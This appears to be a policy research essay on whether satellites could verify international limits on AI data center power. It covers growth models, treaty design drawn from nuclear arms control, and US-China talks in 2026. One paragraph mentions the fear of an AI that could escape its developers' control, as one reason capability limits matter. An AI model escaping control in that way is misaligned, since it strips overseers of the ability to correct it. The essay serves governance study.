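On newer figures, site power would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, from the current record of 1,246 MW to the 2,263 MW that Epoch AI projects for Fairwater in the second quarter of 2028. With g = 1.5, the three-year level arrives after 3.8 years if a is 3 and 3.6 years if a is 6, so the cap would delay it by ten months or less. The true value of g is probably higher, because Epoch lists planned sites only once construction has started, and a company that builds as fast as SpaceXAI could still start a larger site in 2027.

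The historical trend is uncertain too. Epoch AI estimated that compute at the largest site grew 3.3-fold a year, from a fit to only ten record-holders. When it varied the data at random within their likely errors, the middle 90 percent of results ran from 2.3 to 5.1. If h is 1.4, that range gives a g between 1.6 and 3.6, and a delay between 1.0 and 2.7 years when a is 3.

Power may also grow more slowly for reasons unrelated to a treaty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data center projects canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. The more such opposition slows construction, the less an international cap can add to the delay.

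Better chips may also soon contribute more to growth in compute than they have so far. Epoch projects that Meta's Hyperion, one of the next record-holders, will have 1,632 MW of power and the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. That is about 2,270 H100 equivalents per megawatt, compared with 1,180 at Colossus 2. If both projections hold, Hyperion will have 31 percent more power than Colossus 2 has now and 2.5 times as much compute.

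### When the same capability fits into a smaller site

A second calculation asks how soon a capability that needs 1,000 MW today could fit into a site that is harder to notice. Growth in site power doesn't matter here, so the time needed to get down to P megawatts is:

t = ln(1,000 / P) / (ln h + ln a)

| Power needed | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 1.6 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
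| 10 MW | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 MW | 4.8 years | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |

The two right-hand columns are more realistic here, because this is a question about catching up.

A cap therefore becomes harder to verify as it becomes less restrictive. The smallest hidden site that could match today's leading systems shrinks by a factor of 4 to 22 each year, much faster than satellites are improving. A 100 MW site wouldn't violate a 1,000 MW cap, and each reduction in size leaves analysts with less to see and less time to see it. A 1,000 MW site would need about 600 chillers like those at Colossus 2, a 100 MW site about 60, and a 10 MW site about six.

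How much this matters depends on what the parties fear. If they mainly fear a rival's lead, a hidden 100 MW site is no worse than before, because the legal 1,000 MW sites have improved just as much and still have ten times the effective compute. But if they fear a particular capability, such as an AI that could escape its developers' control or help someone make a biological weapon, the absolute level of capability matters, and a fixed cap would fail within a year or two even if everyone complied.

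### Does AI research need more compute?

Both calculations hold the rate of algorithmic progress constant, whatever happens to data centers. But much AI research consists of training models to see what works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not contribute directly to a public product.

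Whether researchers could manage without growing compute depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution from how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labor can make up for scarce compute, for instance through better-chosen experiments, but if it is below 1, extra labor soon stops helping.

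Two ways of measuring research compute gave opposite answers about whether labor can replace it. The elasticity was 2.58 when compute was counted in ordinary units, so labor could replace it easily. The second measure counted compute in units of the company's largest training runs, on the reasoning that a new method has to be tested at close to full size. That elasticity was about zero, which would make extra researchers nearly useless without more full-size experiments.

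The data aren't enough to determine which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year.

Neither version suggests that a cap on each site would slow research much, though. A company could still run experiments at as many sites as it liked. If the second version is right, research might even speed up, because the cap would hold down the size of the largest training run while the compute available for testing kept growing. A freeze on all new large data centers, or a cap on a country's total, would restrict experiments as well. Companies could compensate for that by hiring if the first version is right, but not if the second is.

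Scale could matter in another way. Some algorithmic improvements seem to save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found in their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues summarize that work as progress of 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. They also give an extreme version, in which capability C depends on training compute T and algorithmic efficiency A like this:

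C = min(A, T) × T

Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until more compute raises T to A. Under a power cap, T would still grow, but much more slowly than before, because new chips do more computation per megawatt.

The next table shows how sensitive the delay is to all this. It assumes that a would have been 3 without a cap.

| a under the cap | A level due in 3 years arrives after |
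|---|---|
| 1 (algorithms stop improving) | 20 years |
| 1.5 | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 6.6 years |
| 3 (no effect on research) | 4.7 years |
| 6.9 | 3.0 years |
| 10 | 2.6 years |

A cap that slowed research even moderately would hold back the most capable systems for far longer than the simple model implies. A shortage of compute would cancel the cap only if it more than doubled the rate of algorithmic progress, from 3 to 6.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists ways researchers could get around a shortage: extrapolating better from small experiments, making experiments cheaper, or turning to methods that need less compute. These might keep progress going, but no study seems to have shown that a shortage made a laboratory's algorithms improve faster.

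### AI systems that do AI research

Automated research could change the rate of progress more than scarcity would. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, collected the laboratories' own figures. At Anthropic, the share of approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

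There are good reasons to doubt that progress has sped up as much as these figures suggest. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. A share of work is also different from a gain in speed. If AI systems did 26 percent of the original work instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Nobody may have bothered to do some of the AI-led work by hand. GPT-6 also still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

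Cunningham and colleagues calculated how useful AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in compute or staff, which is close to the situation under a freeze. They measured capability on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by 15 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was near zero, so the survey implies about 9 percent per point:

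4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09

That is below the threshold, even though Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and they expect the value is now rising.

Once AI systems could do all AI research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, according to the central estimates that Chan and colleagues use. If a had been 6 before that increase, a capability that needed 1,000 MW would then fit into 100 MW in less than seven weeks, and a cap on power would reduce the logarithmic growth rate by only about 4 percent.

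Those estimates come from three areas of AI research, and for two of them the range of uncertainty includes values at which progress would fade instead of accelerating. They also come from years when compute was growing quickly. Chan and colleagues say that the returns to research would be lower with fixed or slowly growing compute, so the tenfold figure is a poor guide to what would happen under a freeze. Tadepalli leaves the compute bottleneck out of his model.

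AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Under a cap on total compute, chips running these AI researchers would be unavailable for their experiments. A cap on each site would leave chips for both, so it would restrain automated research the least.

### Lowering the cap every year

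The most direct fix is to lower the cap every year. To keep effective compute constant at the largest site, the cap has to shrink by a factor of h × a each year, which is a cut of 76 percent if a is 3 and 88 percent if a is 6. An annual cut of 29 percent would offset only the improvement in chips.

| Years after signature | Offsets chips only | Offsets chips and algorithms, a = 3 | Offsets chips and algorithms, a = 6 |
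|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 714 MW | 238 MW | 119 MW |
| 2 | 510 MW | 57 MW | 14 MW |
| 3 | 364 MW | 13 MW | 2 MW |

Satellites could check the first steep cut fairly well. If a is 3, a 1,000 MW site that ignored the cut would be 4.2 times over the new limit. A single estimate would set off the alarm 63 percent of the time even with the larger error assumed for a closed country, and almost always with Epoch's usual accuracy.

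Under a steep schedule, the limit would fall to 13 MW or less by the third year. It would then apply to hundreds of small data centers that are hard to recognize and have nothing to do with AI. Such a schedule could therefore work under remote observation for perhaps two years.

The 29 percent schedule would be far easier for owners to accept. It would also be useful, because the three-year level would arrive after 6.2 years if a is 3, or 5.0 years if a is 6. A cut of that size is too small to confirm by estimating a site's megawatts, so the treaty could instead require each owner to remove 29 percent of the site's coolers every year, which an analyst can check by counting. If the power formula overstates the power of one type of chiller, it does so by the same proportion for the chillers removed and those that remain, so the error cancels.

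Owners would remove their spare coolers first. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha site could apparently support 2.4 times the IT power that Epoch lists, so the first two annual cuts might not affect the computers there. The rule also wouldn't work at New Carlisle, where no coolers are visible.

### Review clauses

A treaty could instead leave the cap fixed and require the parties to review it on a set date. Daley expects disputes over when better training methods have made an agreed compute threshold obsolete. He also thinks joint technical testing for AI limits would have to run in short, revisable cycles, because the equivalent work on nuclear tests took two decades.

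Reviews would have to be frequent, because effective compute at the cap would grow by a factor of 4 to 8 in one year and 18 to 71 in two. Over five years, the term of the 1972 missile freeze, it would grow about 1,300-fold even if a were only 3.

A review also needs evidence, and estimates of a vary so widely that a government ahead in algorithms could easily argue that progress had been slow.

The outcome of a failed review therefore matters more than how often reviews take place. If the old cap stays in force, a party that benefits from a loose cap can keep it by prolonging the talks. If the treaty schedules cuts that take effect unless both sides agree to suspend them, delay favors the tighter limit. Remote observation could support either arrangement, because the new limit would be in megawatts or coolers like the old one, but it could contribute almost nothing to the argument about algorithms.

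### Limits on chips and on research

The other repairs would act directly on h and a. The table compares them with a falling cap. "Half-speed research" means that the logarithm of a grows half as fast, which turns 3 into 1.7 and 6 into 2.4.

| Measure | Arrival of the three-year level, a = 3 | Arrival of the three-year level, a = 6 | Could satellites check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 4.7 years | 4.2 years | Yes, with a wide margin of error |
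| Cap that falls 29% a year | 6.2 years | 5.0 years | Mostly, by counting coolers |
| Fixed cap and no better chips | 6.2 years | 5.0 years | The cap only |
| Fixed cap and half-speed research | 7.7 years | 7.2 years | The cap only |
| Cap that falls by h × a each year | Never | Never | For about two years |

In this model, stopping the installation of better chips has the same effect as lowering the cap by 29 percent a year. The falling cap is the better choice for an agreement without inspectors, because satellites can detect the removal of outdoor coolers but not the replacement of chips indoors. Satellites could also check a ban on new chip factories, but the ban would take effect too slowly to replace either measure.

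Limits on research would have the largest effect if they worked. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* includes them because better algorithms could keep making AI more capable even if large training runs were banned. The draft would prohibit research that contributes to frontier AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

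Satellites can't do any of that. The draft relies partly on there being few people who can do such research, and it estimates their number at thousands or tens of thousands. Automated research would weaken this check, because a government could replace many of the people worth interviewing with AI systems in an ordinary-looking data center.

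## What would a first agreement based on remote observation contain?

A government might want a mutual limit on data centers even if it expected some cheating. It would learn sooner about a rival's large expansion, and it would have less reason to add capacity in case the rival was doing the same. But it would have to let the rival check on it, which carries risks.

### Why states resist verification

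The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because verification can double as spying. As Daley summarizes their reasoning, each state needs to see enough of the other's program to judge compliance, but the same access can reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later crisis or war. In simplified form, let t<sub>min</sub> be the least access that would reveal important cheating, and t<sub>max</sub> the most access that the observed state can safely give. An agreement is possible only if:

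t<sub>min</sub> ≤ t<sub>max</sub>

Satellites make this condition easier to meet. Rivals already photograph each other's data centers, so a limit they can check with those photographs requires almost no new access, far less than inspections would.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that it matters whether outsiders can tell the weapon apart from permitted things and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry. If outsiders can't tell the difference, someone has to look more closely, which raises t<sub>min</sub>. A close look also exposes unrelated secrets when forbidden and ordinary work share a building, and this lowers t<sub>max</sub>.

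Missile silos are easy to recognize and stand apart from civilian industry. Biological weapons production is hard to recognize and hard to separate from civilian industry, because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents. Daley places large AI computing sites between the two, though not neatly. Which one they resemble more depends on what the agreement limits.

| What the agreement limits | Can outsiders tell it apart? | Embedded in civilian industry? |
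|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Yes | Hardly |
| All large data centers | Usually, once the cooling equipment is in place | Deeply |
| AI data centers only | Rarely | Deeply |
| Certain training runs | No | Deeply |
| Biological weapons work | No | Deeply |

A limit on all large data centers is therefore best suited to satellite monitoring. It would still impose an economic cost on civilians. A bank, for example, might be unable to build a bigger data center, although no foreigner would see inside the one it has.

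The parties would also have to decide how much undetected cheating they could accept. Nancy Gallagher, who wrote a history of the politics of nuclear verification, argues that technical evidence narrows this choice but doesn't settle it. Daley gives the example of hiding a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. Opponents of a complete test ban assumed this would work well and called the ban unverifiable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out and what would happen to a government that got caught.

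Opponents of a data center limit could do the same with hidden chillers or a dozen small sites linked by cable. Daley expects a vicious circle, in which doubts lead to demands for more access, and more access increases the fear of spying. An agreement without inspectors avoids much of that fear, but its supporters have little to offer when doubts arise.

### The nuclear proposal as a model

The most detailed recent plan for arms control without inspectors is *Inspections Without Inspectors*, the 2025 proposal by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and a Princeton researcher for replacing New START. It relies on "cooperative technical means", in which a state actively helps the other side observe it by satellite, whereas national technical means (NTM) mostly require a state not to obstruct the other side's satellites.

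Under the proposal, the United States and Russia would first reaffirm New START's limits, resume exchanging data and notifications, and promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring. They would then start exposing weapons to satellites on request. For example, the observing side would choose a silo and a time window, and the other side would open the silo door.

FAS has some evidence that monitoring from a distance can work. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. However, American analysts had years of inspections and data exchanges to build on, and a data center agreement would start without that kind of record.

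### A draft agreement

Adapted to data centers, the same plan might read like this:

A first agreement would cover every data center whose roofs exceed 10,000 square meters or that has more than 30 outdoor chillers, whatever its purpose, and would ban sites above 5,000 MW of facility power. Each party would list its covered sites within 120 days, update the list every 90 days, and give 60 days' notice before anyone lays foundations for a new hall or starts converting a building. No party would obstruct state-owned or commercial satellites that observe covered sites, or allow covers over outdoor cooling or power equipment there for any reason. New halls would have their cooling equipment outdoors. Owners would mark every hall with a number that satellites can read and block the entrances of halls they have agreed not to finish. A joint commission would meet within 14 days of a question about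 a site, and either party could require work there to stop for up to 60 days while the commission discusses it, no more than six times a year. The agreement would have no end date, but a party could leave on six months' notice and would observe the limits until then.

The numbers are illustrative. Assuming a PUE of 1.4, the 5,000 MW ceiling is nearly three times the facility power of Colossus 2. No owner would have to shrink a site, and even a poor estimate could expose a serious breach. The ceiling would restrain nobody at first, because the largest site would take about 15 months to reach it at the historical growth rate. Parties that wanted more restraint could replace the ceiling with a construction freeze or a cap that falls each year, with few changes to the other six clauses.

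**Declarations** would make the search for hidden sites more useful. If countries had to list their large data centers, any large data center missing from the list would be a violation, whatever its power or purpose. An analyst who found one wouldn't also have to show that it broke a limit.

The 120-day and 90-day periods come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whose register would also record the type and serial number of each chip. Satellites can't check those details, so the draft above leaves them out. New START's twice-yearly data exchange would be too slow here, because a project as fast as Colossus 2 could start just after one exchange and be nearly finished by the next. With updates every 90 days, at least two would come during its construction.

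A list of site coordinates could also be used to choose targets for an attack. MIRI's draft treats this as an advantage, because gathering chips at known sites makes them easier to watch and to strike in a crisis. A government might consider it a drawback, although its rivals have probably already located its largest sites.

**Non-interference** should cover commercial satellites because governments can publish the images those satellites take. FAS points out that a state could then publicly accuse a violator without revealing how good its own spy satellites are. The parties would also have to promise not to order their own satellite companies to withhold such images.

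**The ban on concealment** follows SALT II's rule on silo shelters, which applied regardless of the owner's reasons. It can't solve the problem of existing sites such as New Carlisle, where no coolers are visible. Their owners would have to declare how much power they use, and outsiders would have few ways to check those figures.

**Cooperative measures** could be cheap. FAS suggests painting codes on bombers so that satellites can identify each one. Numbers painted on the roofs of data halls would similarly prevent arguments about which hall a declaration referred to. A numeral five meters tall would span about 17 pixels in a satellite image with 30-centimeter resolution, which should be readable.

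FAS also has an idea for monitoring weapons stores that would suit unfinished data halls. The owner lays metal chains across the access roads. Wind can't move them, but a truck would, and radar satellites could detect the change by comparing earlier and later images. Concrete blocks in front of the doors would slow any delivery, because moving them takes heavy equipment that satellites can see. This could help verify that nobody was filling an empty shell with computers. It wouldn't work at a running data center, where trucks come and go daily.

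**The disputes clause** sets deadlines because a builder could otherwise finish a data center during the talks. The Standing Consultative Commission had no such deadlines. The limit of six stoppages a year keeps a rival from halting every legal project.

According to FAS, inspections rarely uncover violations, and a party's refusal to explain itself is a better sign of cheating. The commission could therefore be useful even if its members never agreed on what an image showed. Daley adds that the parties should decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be, such as losing market access.

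**Easy exit terms** make signing less risky, but they also make it easier for a later president to drop the agreement. FAS wants its nuclear agreement to have no fixed duration and to be easy to leave, and it would accept an informal arrangement that avoids ratification. Six months' notice would let a departing party order chips and prepare designs while it still observed the limits, but it would also give the others time to prepare.

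### What would go beyond remote observation

Satellites alone can check only part of this package. The table shows what each part requires and what the other side would still have if cooperation ended.

| Part | What it requires from the observed state | What remains if cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit | Nothing, if equipment is outdoors | New images |
| Declarations | Written statements | The last list, which goes out of date |
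| Non-interference and no concealment | Restraint | Images of whatever is still uncovered |
| Roof numbers, chains and concrete blocks | Minor work at each site | Earlier images to compare with new ones |
| Joint commission | Regular meetings and answers | Only the record of past answers |
| Calibration visits, if added | Access for visitors with power meters | Measurements that stay valid until the equipment changes |

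FAS hopes that visits could resume once the parties trust each other more, starting with places that supposedly contain no nuclear weapons. Inspectors would confirm that a site had none, and satellites would then monitor it for changes. The same approach could resolve many false alarms about data centers. If an analyst suspected a large building that its owner called a warehouse, one short visit could show whether it was one, and nobody would have to enter a computing hall. Satellites could then monitor the site for new chillers or a substation.

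### A quick start, or false assurance?

One argument for such an agreement is that governments could negotiate it relatively quickly and learn to work together by carrying it out. FAS makes this case for its nuclear plan and adds that the monitoring skills and data would stay useful even if relations got worse. MIRI wants far stricter controls on AI but proposes starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, as earlier arms control did.

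In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) reject the comparison with arms control. They want experts from the two countries to exchange methods for testing and controlling models, without either country making its actions depend on the other's. They think the countries could discuss restrictions only after a gradual process had restored some trust.

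Their approach makes sense for safety testing, where each side benefits from doing the work whatever the other does. It makes less sense for limits on data centers, because a country that stops building alone may fall behind. Such limits also require less trust than a promise about how a laboratory tests its models, since each side can check them with its own satellites. But the two approaches could overlap. Each government could publish a list of its large data centers without negotiating, and its rival could compare the list with satellite images.

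A more serious objection is that the agreement would restrict honest governments and give them false assurance about dishonest ones. The draft's size thresholds leave out sites below roughly 50 MW. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips keep improving, such a site could provide a capability that needs 1,000 MW today in about 17 months. A government could then match today's best systems without declaring anything, and politicians might still cite the agreement as proof that the danger was under control.

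The usual reply to concerns about false assurance is that governments would be no better informed without an agreement, since they would have the same satellites but no declarations, no protection against concealment, and nobody obliged to answer questions. This reply is good if the main fear is a sudden large expansion by a rival, but poor if the main fear is a particular dangerous capability, which small sites could eventually support. MIRI's draft restricts research as well as computing for that reason. The parties could reduce the risk by stating in the text that the agreement limits the size of data centers and does not certify that anyone's AI is safe.

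### Whom would the limits favor?

The United States has most of the known large sites, so China could reasonably object to a freeze. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as "a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). At talks in Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls.

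However, some limits would favor China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campuses have 170 MW of IT power at Horinger and 197 MW at Wuhu, and that VNET's campus at Bayin Ulanqab has 221 MW. Together, the three have less than half as much as Colossus 2.

| Limit | Effect on American sites | Effect on these three Chinese sites |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new large data centers | They keep their lead | They stay far behind |
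| Cap of 1,000 MW of IT power per site | Two already exceed it | They could grow 4.5 to 6 times |
| Ban above 5,000 MW of facility power | None is near it | None is near it |

One compromise would be to allow each country the same amount of new construction, for example 500,000 square meters of data hall roofs a year. At the density of the hall planned for Ilion, New York, that area would hold about 4,300 MW. If both countries built the full amount, China's total would grow faster in percentage terms, but the United States would stay ahead for some time.

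Equal megawatts would still not mean equal compute. By Epoch's latest estimates, Huawei's Wuhu campus has about 270 H100 equivalents per megawatt, while Colossus 2 has 1,180, more than four times as many. American export controls probably account for part of the difference, since they keep the best chips out of China. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask for more megawatts to compensate, but satellite images don't show the chips, so the two sides would have to argue over estimates.

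The leading country may have the strongest reason to refuse. Daley writes that if a large lead in AI brings a lasting, decisive advantage, the leader has little to gain from an agreement that makes surprise harder. Agreement is more likely when neither side expects a short lead to last.

### Would limits be unnecessary or harmful?

Opponents also say that limits would hold back a valuable technology for no good reason. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. President Trump warned in August that public opposition to American data centers could give China the advantage.

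These are arguments against one country stopping alone. If China also followed the agreement, it could not get ahead, at least not by building larger sites. The economic part of the objection is harder to answer. A freeze on all large data centers would raise the price of ordinary cloud computing and delay medical or scientific uses of AI, which have nothing to do with the dangers that motivate the freeze.

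The benefits lost would depend on the limit. A fixed cap at the size of today's largest site would delay the next three years of frontier progress by little more than a year if algorithms kept improving sixfold annually. Such a short delay weakens the case against the cap, because the lost benefits would be modest, but it also weakens the case for the cap unless governments used the extra year to make AI safer.

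### What governments are saying at the end of 2026

Neither the United States nor China has proposed limits on data centers. Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and their talks on AI have focused on warnings and communication.

At the September meeting in Washington, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. In its announcement, the White House didn't say when the channel would start or which incidents would justify using it, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former US official, suggested that these modest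 results might be close to the most the two countries' relationship allows.

The dialogue Bessent described in a November 10 speech would include exchanges on testing advanced models before release, but no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Six days later, the United States tightened its chip controls to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licenses for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

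On November 19, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks together and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

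Other accounts of the meeting don't confirm the agreement reported in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Chinese officials have been more open to international rules. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI worldwide, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He described the separate dialogue with the United States as based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that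 set out two conditions for talks with the United States. The talks should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States should first show that any rules bind its own companies, with published rules and outside audits.

The think tank considers the second condition mostly met, because Washington has already restricted the release of some American models. That seems generous, since the government's framework for these restrictions is secret. A limit on data centers would meet the second condition better, because China could watch American companies comply. But it would be less likely to meet the first condition, because the size of a data center affects competition at least as much as security.

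Some of the strongest calls for a slowdown have come from AI companies and their employees. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". The letter did not specify a mechanism, and neither company began a formal pause in response. According to the Egyptian outlet Elbalad, Trump called the warnings a hoax, while Bessent said that company leaders who wanted slower development should slow down themselves.

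Bessent has also given a reason that verification could address. "We can't pause," he said in September. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Satellite images of Chinese construction sites could help show whether China had stopped building, but they wouldn't resolve Trump's objection to controls on AI as such. For now, the easiest part of the package to propose would be an exchange of lists of large data centers, with advance notice of new ones. It would fit into the existing dialogue, give both governments practice in checking each other's statements, and leave them free to keep building.
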